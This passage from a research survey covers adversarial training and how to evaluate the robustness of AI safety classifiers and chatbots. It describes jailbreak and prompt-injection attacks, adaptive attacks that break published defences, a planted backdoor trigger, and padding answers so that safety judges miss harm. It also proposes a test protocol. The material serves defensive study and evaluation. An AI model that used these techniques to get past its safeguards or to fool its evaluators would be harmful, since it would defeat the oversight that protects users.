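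2. Put together 1,000 examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the ordinary training data. The draw favours attacks that are recent or that the classifier still handles badly.
3. Train on these examples and save a copy of the classifier.

The search grows from 8 steps in early rounds to 64 in the last, because later classifiers resist a weak attack almost completely. The researchers tested the saved copies with a stronger, 128-step search.

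On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved, probably because ordinary emails and reviews seldom contain the strings of random-looking tokens that the classifiers learned to resist.

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computation in total. Canale (2026), *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated the size of these effects in a preregistered reanalysis of the published spam data. For classifiers of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the computation needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), where $N$ is the number of parameters. The number of training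 examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$. A classifier ten times as large therefore needs about 0.38 times as many examples, each requiring ten times as much computation, or roughly four times the computation in total.

Pretraining, the initial training on general text, takes ten times as much computation for a model ten times as large. Adversarial training therefore falls from about 0.3% of the pretraining computation for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest. It can still add a lot to a project that uses less computation overall, as with Adv-RM, which tripled the GPU time of a reward model experiment.

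The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. To use similar amounts of compute at every size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the slower schedule may have exaggerated how much compute the small models needed. Among the four smallest classifiers, all trained for 60 rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, so the finding that the required compute grows more slowly than model size is better supported than the figure of 0.60.

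### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

Real attackers don't have to use the attack from training, so Howe and colleagues also tested the classifiers on modified versions of it and on BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix token by token without gradients.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
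| Gradient search, string at the end | Gradient search, string 90% of the way through the text | Larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Gradient search, string at the end | Gradient search, string at the front | No size was reliably protected |
| Random tokens at the end | Gradient search, string at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small classifiers, and less on large ones |

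The strings at the front and the end are the same kind of nonsense, but searching for the one at the front takes much more computation. The researchers therefore ran the test only once per model, though the failure affected models of every size.

The last row shows that computation used to train against a weak attack is largely wasted. In Canale's reanalysis, no classifier trained on random tokens reduced the gradient search's success rate to 10%, regardless of its size or training time. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

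Canale also tested a defender who didn't know what to look for, using chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a planted trigger phrase that made them give a hostile reply. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the behaviour. Safety training without the trigger left the behaviour in place at four of the five model sizes.

### The offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then compared what each side has to spend. On the horizontal axis of their plot is the computation the defender used for adversarial training. On the vertical axis is the computation the attacker needs per message to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means

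$$A = c\,D^{\,s},$$

where $D$ is the defender's computation, $A$ is the attacker's, and $c$ is a constant. If $s = 1$, doubling the defender's spending doubles the attacker's cost. At every model size the researchers tested, the slope was below 1.

The table uses invented units, with $c$ chosen so that both columns start at 10.

| Defender's computation | Attacker's cost per message, slope 0.5 | Attacker's cost per message, slope 1 |
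|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 14 | 20 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

With a slope of 0.5, doubling the defender's computation multiplies the computation the attacker needs by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4. An attacker that needed 10 units for a 2% success rate now needs about 14, so if it also doubles its computation, to 20 units, its success rate rises above 2%. To make the attacker need ten times as much computation, the defender has to use a hundred times as much. The slope is even lower when the attacker switches to an attack that wasn't in the training.

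Even when the slope is below 1, the defender can still deter most attackers. The defender spends computing power on training once, while the attacker spends it on every message, and most attackers give up if each message takes enough. The plot can't show how much is enough.

An attacker may also avoid the computation needed to search on a large model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised suffixes on one open model and tried them on a different 8-billion-parameter chatbot, where they worked for 15% of harmful requests.

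### Could larger models reverse the balance?

Howe and colleagues think that more computing power may favour the defender in the long run, because the curves for larger models lie further up and to the left on their plot of attack compute against adversarial training compute. If that trend continues, attacking a single message will eventually take more computing power than all of the adversarial training did.

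How soon that would happen depends heavily on the rate. Suppose that attacking one message takes a thousandth as much computing power as adversarially training a model with 10 billion parameters. If this ratio grew tenfold with every tenfold increase in model size, the attack and the training would take equal computing power at 10 trillion parameters. If the ratio only tripled, they would be equal at about 20 quadrillion parameters, and no developer could train a model that large. The experiments don't measure the rate precisely enough to choose between such cases.

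The experiments also stop at 12 billion parameters and cover attacks that add a short string to a message with a fixed label. Howe and colleagues point out that more efficient inner searches, such as those that shift a model's activations, could make the defender's slope steeper. Attackers may also find more efficient methods.

Ehghaghi and colleagues provide newer evidence on whether larger models take more computation to attack. They measured the computation needed to get harmful answers to half of a set of requests from Qwen2.5 chatbots with ordinary safety training. The larger chatbot in the table has 14 times as many parameters as the smaller one.

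| Attack | Cost against 0.5 billion parameters | Cost against 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 trillion operations | 399.7 trillion | 20 times |
| Language model revising its prompt | 15.5 trillion | 38.9 trillion | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made disguises | 8.2 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 2.8 times |

The computing power needed for the gradient search grew faster than the model did, which supports the prediction of Howe and colleagues. But the ready-made disguises needed less computing power to begin with, and the amount they needed rose much less. With ten tries per request, they still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger chatbot. The prediction that defence will win is based on the attacks whose computing needs rise most with model size, but an attacker can use others.

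### Scaling laws for image classifiers

On images, more computing helps the defender only up to a point. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is now the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. With perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts a loss of 0.53 after $10^{25}$ operations, thousands of times what their record-setting network used, and 0.48 with unlimited computation.

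Robust accuracy is predicted to plateau near 90% because of this floor, and people could still correctly label about the same share of attacked images. The attackers in FAR.AI's experiment couldn't change the correct label, so their success rate could fall towards zero. The success rate against a filter that faces freely rewritten messages probably has a floor, because some of those messages have no clear label.

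The formula also helps developers divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation as the previous record holder to train a network that was less than a third as large and about one point more robust. But the attack in these experiments always had the same limit and strength, so the formula describes only the effect of the defender's computing power.

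### Computation spent while answering

A defender can also use more computation on each message. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, without training them on the attacks. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled a passage they had been told to ignore. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given attack strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

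Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. Automated attacks seeking harmful information succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning, often by removing any sign of bad intent so that an answer no longer clearly broke the policy. Forty human attackers needed an average of 11.0 tries at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest, but results did not improve steadily over the three levels in between.

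Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, which an attacker may be able to read. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of leaking something, the chance of a leak within $L$ tokens is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. By this measure, one model's resistance to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% with more reasoning. Leaks matter most when the attacker wants a secret, since an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may never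 lead to an action.

Results from 2026 mostly confirm that longer reasoning helps, with diminishing returns. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on harmful requests scattered in pieces through a long text. The share of safe answers was 27.0% at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, but going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors caused by irrelevant text when it reasoned a little than when it did not reason at all, but going from medium to high effort did not further reduce the worst kind of instability. This was an easy test because no attacker had chosen the irrelevant text.

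Attackers can also use more computation at this stage. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's attacker succeeded more often against a GPT-5-series model when the attacker had more computation, whether it made many independent attempts or learned from each failure.

Longer reasoning and adversarial training may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation while answering helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so a little training on attacked data makes that computation more effective. A safety filter that used longer reasoning would have to apply it to every message, harmless or not. A developer could limit the extra computation by reasoning only about suspicious messages, just as Anthropic reserves its larger classifier for them.

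## How can one tell whether a classifier has become robust?

Researchers working on image classifiers often thought a defence was strong because they had tested it only against weak attacks. They published defences with excellent test results, and other researchers soon broke many of them with attacks designed for each one. Tests of text classifiers have the same weakness. In addition, the failures that matter may be too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size, and a language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes.

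### Defences that fell when the attack changed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the slope of the loss useless to an attacker without making the classifier's answers more reliable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. Changing a value from 115 to 116 has no effect, because both become 112, so the slope is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. But the network is no safer, because changing the value from 115 to 123 turns 112 into 128, so a permitted change of 8 reaches the network as a change of 16. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the slope as if it weren't there and find such changes easily.

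The paper defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. It also advises researchers to report the best attack for each input. If three attacks each fool a classifier on 30% of images, together they could fool it on anywhere from 30% of images, if they all succeed on the same ones, to 90%, if they never overlap. A table that lists the attacks separately shows 30% for each in both cases.

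Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the designers had tried to test them adaptively, meaning with attacks tailored to the defence. No single strategy would have broken them all, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this with a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts of earlier ones. For 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. It was about as strong or stronger on the rest.

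*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive tests, although the method scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against changes outside its threat model. Many language model defences have failed as the early image defences did. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 of them with adaptive attacks, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

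### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's robustness. It tested seven published defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents. It compared fixed attacks, which were templates written in advance, with adaptive attackers that could watch what the defended agent did and revise their text.

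For each defence, the researchers recorded the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

The ranking of the defences changed too. The table gives the average success rate over all attacks of each type on the Qwen model.

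| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard, a separate detector | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign, training on attack examples | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON, a second run that hides the user's task | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard, a separate detector | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Sandwiching, repeating the user's request after the outside text | 17.1% | 16.3% |

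A developer choosing by the fixed attacks would have picked PIGuard, which was no better than having no defence once the attackers adapted. Sandwiching did much worse than PIGuard against the fixed attacks but was the second-best defence in the table against the adaptive ones.

Adaptation may not explain the whole gap between the fixed and adaptive results. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, and they chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. However, the adaptive attacks on those 40 cases succeeded no more often against the undefended model than the fixed attacks did on all 420, so the choice of cases probably doesn't explain why the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 3.3% to 33.8%. With only 40 cases, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

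Adversarial training can make a classifier look more robust than it is when the test attacks resemble the training examples. In one pilot, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning wrote extra training examples for the Qwen model, but it kept returning to two templates. After training, average success on five kinds of fixed attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, though success on one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Two of the other kinds were those same templates, so part of the average improvement was not against new attacks. A fresh adaptive search against the retrained model still succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% before training.

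The researchers then rewarded the attacker for strategies unlike its earlier ones, and trained the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The best adaptive attack succeeded against this agent in 3 of the 40 cases. A version trained only on fixed attacks had failed in 20 cases, and one trained on the varied attacks without the other changes had failed in 7. This is good evidence that variety in training matters. But the designers of the defence ran all the attacks, as did the designers of the thirteen broken image defences.

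### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a filter blocks every one of $n$ randomly chosen bad messages. Its true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, and the chance of seeing no failures would then be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

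A perfect score on 1,000 bad messages shows only that the classifier's failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developers would need to test it on 3 million bad messages without a failure.

Comparing two very good filters also requires a large test. If one misses 0.1% of bad messages and the other 0.05%, a test needs about 47,000 bad messages for each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Redwood's main test had about a twentieth as many, too few to show whether adversarial training had lowered its classifier's already low failure rate.

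An attacker can try repeatedly. If each try independently has a chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 0.1%, this is 63% after 1,000 tries. A classifier with a perfect score on 1,000 messages could still have a $p$ as high as 0.3%, which raises the chance to 95%.

### Why random samples say little about a searching attacker

Real attackers don't choose messages at random, and they learn from their failures. Suppose a filter fails only when a message combines one particular topic, language, format and tone, and there are 50 possibilities for each. Only one combination in 6.25 million gets through, so a random test of 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of including it. The developers will almost certainly see no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%. But an attacker who can see the filter's score, and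 notices that it drops a little with each correct choice, can find the four choices one at a time in at most 200 tries.

An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" has much less information to work with, so a test result means little unless the developers say what the attacker could see. Random tests are the right way to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a failure, but they don't measure how hard it is to find one on purpose.

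There are ways to get more out of a random sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look beyond whether a message produced a harmful answer and estimate how likely it was to do so. A message that gets a refusal may still have, say, a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer each time someone sends it. The researchers found that the highest of these chances grows predictably with the number of messages. If $p(n)$ is the level that one message in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

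$$-\ln p(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest messages in the test. Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another third off gives a 4.6% chance for the riskiest message in 10,000, and one more gives 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

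In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 messages based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The forecast is also sensitive to which messages happened to be in the test, because it uses only ten messages.

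*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of $n$ new messages carries a risk above some threshold. If a share $F$ of test messages is at or below the threshold, that chance is $1-F^n$. The researchers estimated $F$ from 30% of a set of 7,725 messages and reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%. The set consisted of 309 requests in 25 wordings each, so the other 70% were probably more like the first 30% than a stranger's messages would be.

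Both methods assume that test messages and later messages come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they studied attackers who don't adapt. If an attacker searches for failures, the forecasts are at best a lower limit on the danger.

### Judges that count the wrong answers

To test a chatbot or the filter around it, researchers have to judge whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, and they mostly use a language model to do this. Tests of image classifiers don't need such a judge.

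*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on that choice. The researchers ran 11 published attack methods on 60 harmful questions, collected answers from GPT-4o mini, and removed those that contained a refusal. People labelled 330 of the remaining answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer showed an understanding of the question and fully addressed it. Of these, 73 met the standard. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports for each scoring method.

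| Scoring method | Answers counted as successful attacks, out of 330 | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | – |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 0 | 77.9% |
| Judge with HarmBench's instructions | 112 | 79.7% |
| Judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark | 305 | 29.1% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 97.3% |

The attack success rate on the same answers is therefore 0%, 34% or 92% depending on the grading method, compared with 22% from the human labels. The agreement rates in the second column are also misleading on their own. Llama Guard never reported a success, but it still agreed with people on 77.9% of the answers because 257 of the 330 attacks had failed. The most accurate of the eight older methods agreed with people on 80.9% but found only about a quarter of the real successes.

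Huang and colleagues' own method picks out the parts of an answer that bear on the original question, then judges whether those parts alone answer it. It works well by their definition of success, but the older methods used other definitions, such as whether the answer broke a company's safety policy, so some of the disagreement between the methods isn't error. All the answers came from a single model, and the researchers warn that attackers could target their evaluator too.

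*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit of 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had labelled all of them harmful, and the human labellers agreed on 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, did only slightly better than a coin flip on average.

That headline result needs qualifying because the researchers labelled only answers that one judge had already marked as successful attacks, which makes the set harder than a normal mix of answers. Other judges may well do much better on plain refusals. The design also leaves out harmful answers that the automatic judge missed, so it can show that attack success rates are too high but not how many successes went uncounted. The labellers checked whether the chatbot complied, regardless of whether its information was correct, which is a more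 lenient test than the one in *JailMeter*.

The judge's mistakes inflated the measured success rate most for an attack that tries thousands of slightly altered versions of a request and stops when the judge labels one a success. With enough tries, the attack will come across one of the judge's mistakes. It had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirmed. People also didn't find that the outputs of most attacks became more harmful as the attack went on. An attack that optimises for a judge's score can over-optimise in the same way as a policy trained on a reward model.

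One remedy is to collect several positive verdicts for each request before counting it as a success. If 22% of positive verdicts are right and the errors are independent, 13 are needed to be 95% sure that at least one is right. In practice more would be needed, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request will probably misread similar ones. Adding judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge that was right 54% of the time overall was right only 17% of the time on answers that the other three had all misjudged.

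Judges can also miss harm when an answer's style changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite the answers as lists, news reports or stories. A person who labelled the rewritten answers afresh agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, the false negative rate of HarmBench's judge rose from 12% to 36% and that of ShieldGemma from 50% to 70%. Lists made almost no difference. These rates are rough because the test had only 50 harmful answers, so the largest rise amounts to 12 answers.

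The researchers then added harmless text to the answers without removing the harmful part. WildGuard, which had been the best judge with a false negative rate of 2%, now classified every harmful answer as safe. A chatbot that had learned to pad its answers this way would seem perfectly safe in a test that relied on WildGuard.

### When the judge resembles the filter

Rando and colleagues point out that a filter can score almost perfectly just because it is similar to the judge. Suppose an unguarded chatbot gives 100 harmful answers, and the judge flags 80 of them. A filter that is a copy of the judge blocks the same 80 and lets the other 20 through. The judge labels those 20 harmless, so the measured attack success rate is zero. A second filter also misses 20 harmful answers, but its mistakes are independent of the judge's. The judge flags about 16 of those 20, so the measured rate is about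 16%, even though the second filter is as good as the first.

The choice of judge matters in adversarial training because developers often use the same model to reward the defender and to measure the result. In *MAGIC*, the judge used to train the chatbot found far fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o did.

Researchers can partly correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, here the share of harmful answers it recognises, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of harmless answers it passes. If the judge reports a harmful share of $\hat p$, the corrected estimate is

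$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity labels 26% of answers as harmful, the corrected share is $0.06/0.70$, or 8.6%, because most of the answers it flags are harmless.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the labels used to estimate the judge's error rates. If the judge's measured specificity is 80% on 100 labelled harmless answers, its true specificity could easily be 75% or 85%, which would make the corrected share 1.5% or 14.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) confirms that the corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when there are few human labels, and that there is no complete remedy for a poor judge. If a judge is close to guessing, the correction's denominator is close to zero. The labels must also come from the same attacks and the same model as the test, since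 the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy changes with both.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Nearly every classifier fails eventually, so some researchers measure how much work an attacker has to do. Each of their measures has its own weakness.

| Measure | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs | Redwood's contractors needed about twice as long after adversarial training | Depends on the skill, tools and pay of the people hired |
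| Training steps a new attacker needs | Sneaky provers generally needed more steps against later verifiers | Covers only attackers trained in that way |
| Search steps in successful attacks | 19 for the new defence of He and colleagues, 11 for MetaSecAlign | Leaves out attacks that never succeeded |
| Computation needed for a chosen success rate | FAR.AI's comparison of attack and defence costs | Holds for one attack, and others may be cheaper |

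The median of 19 steps in the third row is fragile. Adaptive attacks beat the new defence in seven of 240 attempts (2.92%), so the median seems to rest on only those seven successes. A "step" also means something different for each attack. The success rate, with seven successes against the new defence and 30 against MetaSecAlign, is much better evidence.

A curve that shows success at several budgets avoids some of these problems. The next table compares two invented filters. Against filter A, every try has an independent 0.1% chance of success. Filter B always lets the same 5% of requests through and always blocks the rest.

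| Tries per request | Requests that get past filter A | Requests that get past filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |

A test with one try per request would make A look 50 times safer, while a test with 1,000 tries would make B look much safer. Which filter is better depends on how many tries the operator allows before suspending an account. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test stopped too early, because the curve will probably rise further.

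### A test protocol

The evidence so far suggests how a developer could test a retrained classifier:

1. **Fix the system and the rules.** Keep an exact copy of the classifier, including its threshold, and write down what the attacker may change, know and spend, and what counts as success. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether a later result concerns the same system.
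2. **Use attackers that played no part in training.** Hold back whole families of strategies, and not just some examples of each, since a model can learn two templates and look robust to both. Include people as well as programs, and don't treat a bounty programme that ends without a winner as proof.
3. **Let them adapt.** Give the attackers access to the final classifier, tell them how it works, and let them revise their attacks. Then run the same attackers on the unprotected system or on a puzzle with a known solution. If they fail there too, the test says nothing about the classifier.
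4. **Report the whole budget curve.** State the number of tries, the computation and the hours of human work at each point. For each request, count the best of all the attacks.
5. **Have people check the judge.** Choose a judge that isn't related to the filter or to the grader used in training. Ask people to label random samples of both its positive and its negative verdicts, separately for each attack, and publish the corrected rate with its interval.
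6. **Measure harmless traffic at the same threshold.** Include ordinary messages and harmless ones in the style of the attacks. An estimate of a 0.1% false positive rate that is accurate to within 0.02 points takes about 96,000 ordinary messages. For an agent, check that it still completes the user's task. In the tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard cut the success of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, but the agent then finished the user's task in only 25.5% of the attacked runs, down from 44.5% without a defence.
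7. **Retire the test after using it.** Developers will want to train the next version on the attacks that worked, and they should. Those attacks can then show whether the classifier has forgotten anything, but measuring its robustness again takes new ones, preferably from new attackers.
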